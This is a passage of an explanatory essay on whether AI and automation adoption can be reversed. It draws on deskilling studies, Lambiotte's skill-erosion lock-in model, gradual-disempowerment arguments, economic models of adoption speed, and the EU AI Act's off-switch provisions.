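Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues came across the problem while interviewing the firm's staff about automation in general, and described it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). They went back several times and gave a fuller account, based on 25 interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). Such accounts are rare because few companies want researchers to observe staff who are struggling to do their jobs.

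### How the accountants lost the skill

When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation it records in its own accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Someone has to track that difference for every asset every year to keep the two sets of figures reconciled. The rules offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by working through cases.

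The program did all of this and hardly ever made a mistake. It followed fixed rules, which its maker updated whenever the tax law changed. Because it was so reliable, the accountants gradually stopped following what it was doing, stopped keeping up with the law, and stopped checking the reports they sent to the tax office. One recalled that when the office queried a report, she pasted in the program's explanation. The program could also show how it reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked.

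Managers had no reason to worry either, because the work was getting done faster. They put one accountant in charge of keeping up with the rules, encouraged the others to attend outside training, and never tested anyone. The accountant in charge was unhappy about losing the program and left soon after the decision, and the firm lost most of its remaining knowledge of the subject.

Skill erosion was only part of the problem. One of the accountants had never done this work by hand before the program arrived, so she had no manual skill to lose. In a workplace with normal staff turnover, this could matter more than forgetting. Ten years after a system arrives, many of the people using it will never have learned the old method, and a refresher course won't be enough for them.

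### About two years to recover

The program still worked, but senior managers wanted one accounting system for the whole company and didn't realise how much the old program did. The accountants didn't fully know either, so they couldn't tell them. The firm left the feature that allocated depreciation differences out of the new system because it thought the feature was a luxury. Nobody did the allocation by hand, and months passed before clients and the tax office began asking why the figures didn't match. One client asked how it could trust the firm's numbers at all.

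The firm paid consultants from the program's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports. The accountants studied the law and worked out the program's methods from old client files they could still open. They also wrote manuals, and the firm made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't say whether or when those skills recovered completely.

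Nobody has published the cost of returning to manual work, but it included consultants, training and a lot of staff time. One accountant who had mostly done ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The managers hadn't budgeted for any of this because they thought they were only changing software. If they had asked the accountants to handle a few clients without the program for a month, they would probably have discovered the problem before giving the program up.

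The evidence is what interviewees remembered, and only four of them had lost the skill themselves. Nobody tested them before or after. Some of the trouble came from a badly handled software change, which can happen even in an office full of experts. But these accountants didn't know that someone had to allocate the depreciation differences, which experts would have known.

People may notice sooner that they are losing skills if they sometimes work without the automation. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a 2026 study of hospital staff who plan radiotherapy with AI, one planner said she had become slower without it, and several colleagues said much the same. One doctor plans at least one case a week without the AI to stay in practice.

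### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence on AI and professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and marks anything suspicious. Hospitals measure doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop cancer afterward.

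Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Zhou (2025) summarises the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

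This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which strongly affects what they find.

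The patients also differed, but the best-documented difference makes the result look stronger. Women made up 62% of patients before the software arrived and 55% afterwards. Adenomas are more common in men, so the detection rate should have risen slightly. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for differences like this, though they couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that real skill loss should also have reduced the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths. Neither fell by a statistically significant amount. But the average number of adenomas found per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, proportionally about as large a fall as in the main result. Doctors found advanced growths no less often than before, but they found only about 90 in the whole study, so the study could easily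 have missed a moderate decline.

### A contrary result from Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI software. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

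| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, including those with AI |
| When the later unaided examinations took place | During months when doctors also used AI | After the AI had gone |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%; less experienced 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | Not part of this comparison | Experienced 26.7%; less experienced 39.5% |
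| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%; less experienced 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of almost a year and a half passed between their first and last periods, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

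Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect is temporary. A doctor who uses the software on Monday may look less actively on Tuesday, then return to old habits once the software is permanently removed. An earlier experiment provides some support for this, as it found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on.

Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps. If they ignored it, they would have kept practising their own skills. Neither study would then be much evidence for or against the other, because only one included doctors who had come to depend on AI.

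A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors working without AI found more large growths and detected invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. That would be a serious problem with using the software, but it would not mean that doctors had lost skill.

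*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study as direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. It seems quite plausible that doctors look less carefully when they are used to having help. It is much less plausible that skills built over 28 years wore away in three months, and the Polish study doesn't show that they did.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

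Experiments can remove the doubts about timing by deciding at random who gets AI. The most carefully controlled recent example is the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 667 Americans online, tested them on simple fractions, and then gave them 11 fraction problems. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 beside the page. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so participants could get an answer by asking. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

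The group that previously had the assistant solved 71% of those last problems, compared with 77% for the group without it. They also skipped slightly more, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Their first experiment had produced a much bigger gap, 57% against 74%, partly because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, while those without it were more likely to fail, so the unaided group ended up stronger than it should have been. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before introducing the assistant, and the gap shrank to about a third of that size. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found worse performance after the AI was removed.

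How people used the assistant seems to have affected how well they did without it. In the second experiment, 61% of participants said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. But participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who was willing to make an effort. Effort may also explain some of the main result, because payment didn't depend on getting the answers right, and an accountant with a tax deadline has more reason to keep trying.

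The experiment mainly shows how AI can prevent practice, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. Those without the assistant had just practised 11 problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, while many of the others had practised very little. Skill erosion starts with this lack of practice, but it would take months to show that a lasting loss follows. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes the same point about this group of experiments. It also describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which a chatbot that answered freely harmed later performance, while a version designed to guide students largely avoided the harm.

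Some experiments find no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to diagnose a problem did no worse when they later answered questions about it on their own, and those with less education did slightly better. However, the questions covered the problem they had just worked on, so they could use what the AI had explained, while Liu's participants had to solve new problems.

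In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently did worse without AI than their earlier results with it suggested. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Either way, for a manager who counts on staff as a fallback, a team's output with AI is a poor guide to what it could do in an outage.

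### A model of dependence

These studies look at individuals or small groups. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study when a whole population that relies on AI would go back to working without it.

Each worker in the model has a skill *s* between 0 and 1. Working alone earns *s*, so an expert earns 1. Working with AI earns *b*, whatever the worker's skill. Skill rises towards 1 while people work alone and fades towards 0 while they use AI. From time to time, each worker looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy how they work. Copying is more likely if the colleague earns more. Workers don't consider what they themselves would earn after switching, even though someone who has lost their skill would at first earn almost nothing alone.

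Suppose everyone starts as an expert. The first person to try AI earns *b*, and everyone else earns 1. AI spreads only if *b* is above 1, meaning that using AI earns more than expert work.

Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that their skill is zero, and one worker stops using it. She earns nothing at first, then more as she relearns, but at any moment she may copy a colleague and go back to AI. Independent work spreads only if, on average, more than one colleague copies her before she goes back. Lambiotte shows that this happens only if her skill, averaged over the time she works without AI, is greater than *b*.

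That average depends on a race between relearning and giving up. Lambiotte compares the two speeds using ρ, the rate at which skill returns divided by the rate at which people switch. If pay differences have very little influence on whom people copy, her average skill is

ρ / (1 + ρ)

and the population goes back only if *b* is below this number.

In Lambiotte's main example, ρ is 0.4. Suppose workers reconsider their use of AI once a week and skill takes about five weeks to adjust. Someone who has just given up AI sees only AI users around her and copies one about half the time, so she returns to AI after about two weeks. Two weeks divided by five gives 0.4. The threshold is then 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29.

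The fuller calculation gives 0.32, because it lets pay influence the choice. The least skilled people are then the quickest to go back to AI, so those still working without it are more skilled than the simple average implies. Lambiotte checked this with simulations of 10,000 AI users and 20 people who had given it up. Independent work stopped spreading at a value of *b* between 0.30 and 0.34.

When AI is worth between 0.32 and 1, whether people use it depends on where they started. At 0.6, for example, experts will turn it down, while people who already depend on it will keep it, even though they would all earn more in the long run if they relearned the work. This is lock-in, as in the invented shop that had let its cashiers go. The return cost here is the income people forgo while they relearn.

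### Why relearning matters more than forgetting

The threshold doesn't depend on how fast people forget, because in a fully dependent population everyone has already lost the skill. It depends only on how much skill someone who gives up AI can regain before going back to it. If people relearn twice as fast, ρ doubles to 0.8 and the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so they would abandon an AI worth 0.45 that they would otherwise have kept.

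How fast skill fades matters while some people still work without AI. In the main example, when AI is worth 0.6, the tipping point is about 59% of people using it. Above that share, if skills have had time to adjust, everyone ends up using AI. The tipping point drops to 48% if skill fades twice as fast and rises to 71% if it fades half as fast.

The accounting firm's experience shows why the speed of switching belongs in the formula. Its staff took much longer than five weeks to relearn their work, and they asked for the automation back. Most of them would probably have reopened the old program when the work got difficult, but their managers had removed it, so they had to keep practising. In the model, people who can't switch back have a very high ρ, and the threshold approaches 1. An employer can therefore bring about a return to unautomated work that individuals would abandon, provided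 it is willing to pay for the difficult months of relearning.

### Whose skill counts

Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can still end up in opposite states, depending on who is skilled. In Lambiotte's example, AI is again worth 0.6, 70% of people use it, and everyone is either fully skilled or completely unskilled. Suppose that 60% of the population is skilled. By Lambiotte's estimate of the dividing line, the population returns to independent work if the skilled people are everyone who works without AI and 43% of the AI users. Everyone ends up using AI if the skilled people are only 30% of those working without AI and 73% of the AI users.

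In this example, skill held by someone who currently works without AI counts about three times as much as skill held by an AI user. An expert working without AI earns 1, colleagues can see this, and some of them copy her. An expert using AI earns 0.6, the same as a beginner using AI, so her skill doesn't influence her colleagues. Her skill helps only once she stops using AI, and it fades until then. The ratio falls to about two and a half if skill fades half as fast, and rises to about five if it fades twice as fast.

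The comparison is between people who use AI now and people who don't, and some of the second group may have used it before and relearned the work. People who never adopted AI are the safest source of skill, because their skills have never had a chance to fade. Ford benefited in a similar way because it could still find engineers with decades of experience. A company that tracks only its staff's average skill could fail to notice that the last people who regularly do the work by hand are close to retirement, because the average may still be high.

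### When a low price ends

A temporary improvement in AI's value can have a permanent effect. The value of AI-assisted work after paying for the AI is *b*, so AI companies could raise it temporarily by charging very little for a while. Lambiotte simulates a population that mostly works without AI when *b* is 0.6. The simulation raises *b* to 1.2 for a limited time, then returns it to 0.6. A few people always try something different at random, so there is always somebody to copy.

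While the price of AI is low, it makes sense to use it, because it is worth more than even an expert's work. But people stop practising, and their skill fades. By the time the price goes back up and AI is again worth less than an expert's work, few experts are left. Anyone who stops using AI earns less than 0.6 until she has relearned most of what she lost.

One or two extra weeks of the good period can determine whether a population stays dependent. When the period lasted 15 weeks, on the same illustrative timescale, none of 20 simulated populations stayed dependent. At 16 weeks 30% did, and at 17 weeks all did. If skill fades faster, a shorter period is enough to cause lasting dependence. Lambiotte followed the populations for another 400 weeks and notes that some would eventually escape by chance.

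### What would test the model

Lambiotte hasn't fitted the model to data, so 0.32 and 17 weeks aren't predictions about any real workplace. Nobody knows what ρ is for accountants or programmers, and it is probably much higher for cashiers than for Ford's engineers.

Some of the assumptions also exaggerate the danger. In the main version, skill doesn't affect an AI user's pay, but in most jobs skilled people get more out of AI because they notice its mistakes. When Lambiotte adds this to a slightly different version of the model, the width of the range of values in which people can get stuck shrinks from 0.24 to as little as 0.05. Dependence is also weaker if AI-assisted work looks alike and so loses value as more people produce it. Nobody in the model plans ahead, although real workers and employers sometimes do.

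Other assumptions could make the model too optimistic. Everyone in it can regain full skill with enough practice, and nobody retires. It includes no new workers who have never learned the job, apart from the few people who change their behaviour at random. At the accounting firm, one of the people who struggled most had never learned the manual method.

A good test needs to measure forgetting and relearning separately in the same people. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) explains how an employer could do this by regularly giving staff tasks to complete without AI. The employer could then measure how fast their skills fade over months of heavy reliance on AI and how fast they recover with more hands-on work.

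*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study. A company would introduce an AI tool to its teams in random order and test each team's unaided work during the rollout. On any date, some teams would have had the tool for a year and others not at all, so a busy winter would affect them all alike. To estimate ρ, the company would also have to take the tool away from some teams long enough to see them relearn, and let others choose when to go back to it.

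The claim about temporary low prices needs a different experiment. A software company could give teams free access to an AI tool for random periods of one month to a year, then charge everyone the full price. If Lambiotte is right, teams will remain dependent on the tool after long offers, while short offers will have little lasting effect. But people may keep paying after a long trial because they have learned that the tool is good. To distinguish this from dependence, the researchers would have to test how well people work without AI before the offer and after it ends.

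## Arguments over whether advanced AI can be rolled back

The Finnish accountants relearned much of their work because their managers removed the old program and kept paying them while they practised. An economy that relied on AI for much of its work would have no manager to do this. Researchers disagree about whether such an economy could go back to working without AI, and the answer affects how fast governments and firms should adopt it.

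*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change in society practically irreversible if no group that wanted to undo it would have the knowledge and resources to do so. By this demanding definition, a firm that could afford to bring its staff back but prefers to keep its software has made a reversible choice. Some of the arguments are therefore about whether people could go back, and others are about whether anyone with the power to do so would want to.

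### Reasons to expect a way back

Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and Ford have already changed their minds about AI. But all three kept their software, and they acted early, when people who knew the work were still on the payroll, at a supplier or recently retired. If an employer tries this in 2036, most of its younger staff may never have done the job without AI. The cases are good evidence that an early, partial return to human work can be cheap, but they are weak evidence about a late or complete one.

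AI that runs on its maker's computers is also easier to withdraw than a machine in a shop. But when OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew models, their users moved to others, so those cases don't show that anyone could do without AI.

AI may also help organisations replace old software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the programmer Jarred Sumner (July 2026), describes how he moved Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. If this becomes normal, organisations will no longer depend on the only supplier that understands their outdated code, the way the Post Office depended on Fujitsu.

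A move like this suits AI because an engineer can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. A faithful copy of Horizon would have reproduced its bugs, and the Post Office would still have had to connect the copy to the banks and install it in every branch. Cheap rewriting also helps an organisation replace one program with another, but this does not reverse the automation. It could increase dependence on AI. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new dependencies to form as AI takes over more software production. If AI rewrites half a million lines in days, perhaps nobody will have read them all, and the owner will need AI to maintain them.

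Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect plenty of time to correct mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations and laws change slowly however good the models become. Many mistakes would then come to light while most workplaces still had their old methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists causes of delay such as regulatory approval, worries about liability and missing infrastructure. It also gives the opposing view, that earlier technologies are a poor guide because AI can help people adopt it.

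Recent experience partly supports both sides. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu said in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected but that firms were still slow to use them in production. The pace could change if AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that faster progress could make the transition more costly and outpace regulators and courts.

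A slow rollout helps only if someone uses the time to check for problems. The Post Office didn't, although complaints about Horizon began while it was still installing the system. People's skills can also fade during a slow rollout, so one that nobody is checking could make going back harder.

### Failures that nobody notices

Most of the reversals in earlier sections began with a failure that the people affected could see, such as the lowered A-level grades. More capable systems make fewer obvious mistakes, so they will produce fewer of these warnings.

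Suppose a manager checks ten of a system's answers. If one answer in five is wrong, she has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. If one in 1,000 is wrong, her chance is 1%, and she would need to check about 2,200 answers to get back to 89%.

Rarer mistakes don't always mean less harm, because organisations give more work to a system they trust. A system that errs in one case in 1,000 makes as many mistakes as one that errs in one case in five if it handles 200 times as many cases. Some harms also don't look like mistakes. If lending software turns down slightly too many applicants from one part of a city, each applicant sees only their own refusal, which could well be correct.

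An organisation that measures its results can detect a failure before anyone notices it. Dollar General's analysis of its self-checkout purchases found losses that no employee could have added up by watching the tills. Better AI should make checks like this cheaper and more thorough.

Such checks help only if someone in charge wants to know the results. Dollar General had a reason to check because it was losing its own money, but a benefits office that saves money on every wrongful refusal has much less reason to do so.

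The known cases can't show how much visibility matters, because visible failures were the easiest for researchers to find. The arithmetic is the better reason to worry, since it applies wherever people judge a system by the mistakes they happen to see.

### Rivals that keep the AI

Competition may prevent a firm from rolling back AI even after the firm notices a problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind those that hand more decisions to AI, and may eventually be unable to compete.

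Suppose two accountancy firms each charge £100 for a job that costs them £95. Both adopt AI, which cuts the cost to £85, and competition brings the price down to £90. They still make £5 a job. If one of them goes back to its old method, it loses £5 a job, although the same method was profitable when neither firm had AI. In the formula from the first section, the rival's AI has lowered *h*, the yearly value of the old method, even though the method works as well as it did before.

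*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that even a small advantage could be enough to prevent a rollback, because a firm may not be able to give up a saving that its competitors still have. Small differences in growth also accumulate. A company that grows by 2% a year while its rival grows by 3% will be about 9% behind after ten years and 25% behind after 30.

Competition can also push firms to reverse automation, as it seems to have done at Booths and Kroger. A firm whose automation hurts its own business will lose customers until it changes course. Competition keeps a firm from going back only when the AI is profitable for that firm.

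The danger is therefore greatest when AI is profitable for firms but harmful to other people. No firm can then give it up alone without losing out to its competitors, though all of them might manage if they had to do it together. Within one country, a common rule can require this. Long Beach's staffing rule applied to competing stores, so a store that closed its self-checkouts had less reason to fear that a competitor would keep its own open. Countries face similar pressure from each other, in defence as well as trade, but no government above them can impose such a rule.

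### Systems that have to go back together

Returning work from AI to people also takes coordination when AI systems work with each other. Suppose a hospital's AI writes insurance claims and the insurer's AI questions them, both within seconds. If the hospital returned the work to its clerks, they might receive more questions in a morning than they could answer in a week. The hospital could go back only if the insurer slowed down too, which it might not do for one hospital among many.

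The more organisations a rollback involves, the more likely it is that one of them will delay it. If ten organisations each have a 90% chance of being ready on the agreed day, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is about 35%.

People can get into this position without deciding to. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how individuals choose between relying on AI and checking its work. Relying on AI can make sense for each person, but when most people do so, shared standards of knowledge decline and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all been more careful. Hila draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that a widely used technology can keep out a better one. Its users already know how to work with it, other people use compatible products, and large-scale production makes it cheap.

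Hila doesn't think this kind of lock-in has to be permanent. Common standards and institutions that enforce them could make careful checking worthwhile again. Engineers can also design connected systems so that people can take over one part at a time.

### Institutions that no longer need people

The arguments so far assume that somebody wants to roll AI back and has the power to try. Kulveit and colleagues question that assumption. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

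AI could gradually remove the dependence of governments and businesses on ordinary people. If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less, as some oil-rich states do now. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse an order. Companies that profit from AI could use some of their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making limits on AI harder to pass.

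People would then find it hard to insist on a return. They could still vote but could no longer threaten to strike, and politicians might rely on AI to write laws and carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen while living standards were rising, which would hide the loss of influence until it was difficult to reverse. They also expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will soon do, which would make a return harder even before the automation arrived.

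Jedlička's main objection to the account by Kulveit and colleagues, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that it leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that strengthen each other, but say much less about the anger that losing work and influence would provoke. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better at organising than those earlier groups. Countries also differ in their laws and welfare systems, so AI could advance in one while another pushes it back.

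The historical examples give Jedlička's argument only modest support. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power. Jedlička also thinks that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may form a powerful group to defend it, so a political fight over AI could just as well lead to more AI.

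Arkansas is a better counterexample, because the disabled people who got a court to stop the state's algorithm had no work to withhold. Legal rights can protect people who have no economic power, at least as long as judges and legislators are willing to uphold them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will take over much of the legal system too. For their full scenario to happen, AI would have to replace people in nearly every important role, and the courts, elections and protests that might stop it would all have to fail. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is, but every role people keep gives them another chance to object.

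### Whether to slow down

Economists have studied how fast a society should adopt a technology that it may later regret. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. Until that happens, a sector should switch if

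gain from switching now > (chance that the harm appears now) × (chance of being unable to go back) × (loss if the sector is stuck)

As time passes without any sign of harm, people become more confident that there won't be any, so more sectors should switch to AI. The best rollout therefore starts slowly and speeds up later. Private firms tend to move too fast because they would bear only part of any damage.

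In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and any harm takes an average of 20 years to appear. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to stop using it. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly in this example because it would also do more damage if it proved harmful.

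These periods depend heavily on how many sectors could go back. If only one in 20 would be stuck, the same formula gives about 15 years instead of 40, and about 24 instead of almost 60. If every sector could go back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produced more than the old one. The numbers are illustrative, but the only reason to wait is the risk of being unable to go back.

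### Learning about harm by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether they use the technology widely or not at all. They make this assumption mostly for simplicity, and accept that early use might teach people something. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead models harm as something people discover only through use. Laboratory tests can show whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, but they can't easily show how a whole generation of pupils will study once they all have one.

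In Gans's model, wider use of AI makes people more likely to discover any harm early. This is a reason to adopt AI faster, particularly if people can stop using it when they find that it is harmful.

An invented example, based on Gans's model with a return cost added, shows how the two views are related. A country is considering AI tutors for its schools. In full use, they would be worth £100 million a year if they are harmless and cause a net loss of £300 million a year if they damage learning. The chance of damage is 30%, so one year of full use would lose £20 million on average.

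The country is planning for two years. If the tutors are harmful, the chance of finding out in the first year equals the share of schools that use them. If the country discovers harm, it can withdraw the tutors before the second year, at a cost that also depends on how many schools have them. If the first-year rollout is large enough and reveals no harm, every school gets the tutors in the second year.

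| Cost of withdrawing the tutors from every school | Best share of schools in the first year | Expected value over two years |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | All | £50 million |
| £100 million | All | £20 million |
| £150 million | 78% | £7 million |
| £300 million or more | None | £0 |

The risk and the benefits are the same in every row, but as the return cost changes, the best policy goes from tutors in every school to none. In the last row, withdrawing the tutors costs at least as much as another year of harm, so adoption is effectively irreversible.

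The way people learn matters as well. If researchers could find out for certain during the first year, without any school using the tutors, the country should wait, because waiting would be worth £70 million, more than any row in the table. Acemoglu and Lensman have this kind of learning in mind.

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. If adoption can't be undone, Gans also finds that a government optimistic about AI should hold back somewhat. A slightly pessimistic one may still want a limited start to learn more. In the example, if the tutors could never be withdrawn and the chance of harm were 27%, the best first step would be to put them in about 45% of schools.

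In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator doesn't know how much an AI firm has learned privately or how little it cares about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the firm can expand its technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as new information arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo base this advice on the assumption that use of the technology can never shrink, so their result is not evidence that AI is irreversible.

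In another paper, Gans argues that rules that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, often work better than restrictions set in advance. But a court can make a company pay only if someone has noticed the harm and traced it to the company's system. Liability will therefore be least effective against hidden failures, which are also the least likely to prompt a reversal.

### Pilot early, commit late

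*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for a single firm, which can install AI throughout its business now, run a pilot, or wait. Full installation brings benefits at once, but the firm can't recover the cost, and its system may capture only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less and teaches staff how to use AI well. After piloting or waiting, the firm sees how much AI has improved and decides whether to install it fully.

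In one of Tewari's examples, an installed system captures 20% of later improvements. A pilot is then worth 0.117 (in arbitrary units), waiting is worth 0.014 and full installation now is worth −0.098. If the system instead captures 80%, because the firm can easily swap in a better model, full installation now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

Faster progress in AI can give a firm a reason to put off full installation, since it will soon be able to buy something much better. Faster progress can also make a pilot more valuable, if what staff learn will still be useful with the next model.

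Competition can undo this advice. Suppose rivals would take 0.22 units of value from any firm that held back, either by running a pilot or by waiting. In the first version of the example, the pilot is then worth −0.103 and installing now is still worth −0.098. The firm would install a system it expects to lose money on, because every alternative is worse. Tewari allows for such costs but doesn't model how rivals react to each other.

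The model covers the decision to install AI but not the possibility of removing it later. It also assumes that the old way of working will still be available if the firm decides against AI after a pilot. A firm that dismisses its experienced staff during the pilot would lose some of the option value it is paying for. Tewari, who works at an investment firm focused on AI, presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates.

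### When a firm would never go back

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) proves that a cost-minimising firm will never return a task to a person once AI does it more cheaply. Its measure of cost includes risks such as errors, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation.

The proof assumes that the cost of using AI never rises, the cost of using people stays the same, switching between them costs next to nothing, and no rule or shortage limits the firm's choice. Given these assumptions, the result is almost true by definition, because if AI is cheaper today and the gap can't narrow, people will never be cheaper.

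This firm isn't locked in, since it could go back for free. It stays with AI because AI is the better deal. In the earlier formula, *h* − *a* is negative, so the firm would keep the AI even if *R* were zero. That may be good for everyone, but it is a problem if the AI is cheaper only because the firm doesn't count harm to other people.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a change in any of these conditions could bring people back. A new rule can make automation more expensive to run, as in Long Beach, and AI companies could raise their prices once customers rely on their products.

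The assumption about people is just as doubtful, because human work may become more expensive while AI is doing the job. Suppose a task costs £50 when a person does it and £40 with AI, and the AI cost later rises to £55. The firm will go back to using people if its staff can still do the task for £50. If they are out of practice and take so long that it costs £60, the firm will keep the AI and may never go back. Lambiotte's model produces a similar result for a whole workforce after a period of cheap AI.

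Banerjee and colleagues consider a rule requiring people to do at least a certain share of a task. If AI is cheaper than every available person, the firm will give people exactly that share, so whoever sets the minimum decides how much of the task people still do.

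## Rules and practices that keep a way back

A rule that reserved a minimum share of a task for people would keep some of them practised at it, whatever their employer preferred. The main AI rules in Europe and the United States are meant to ensure that someone can switch a system off, but they don't reserve work for people and mostly don't specify who will do the work once the system is off.

### The off switch in European law

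The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a state benefit, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires the companies that develop these systems to build them so that a person can override an answer, choose not to use the system for a particular decision, or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

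The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think its system breaks the EU AI Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Article 79 of the European Union's AI Act, a national regulator that finds a dangerous system breaking the Act must give the company no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the regulator can take the system off the market itself. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

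Most of the duties on companies don't apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) brought into force on 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were meant to follow weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

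| Power or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
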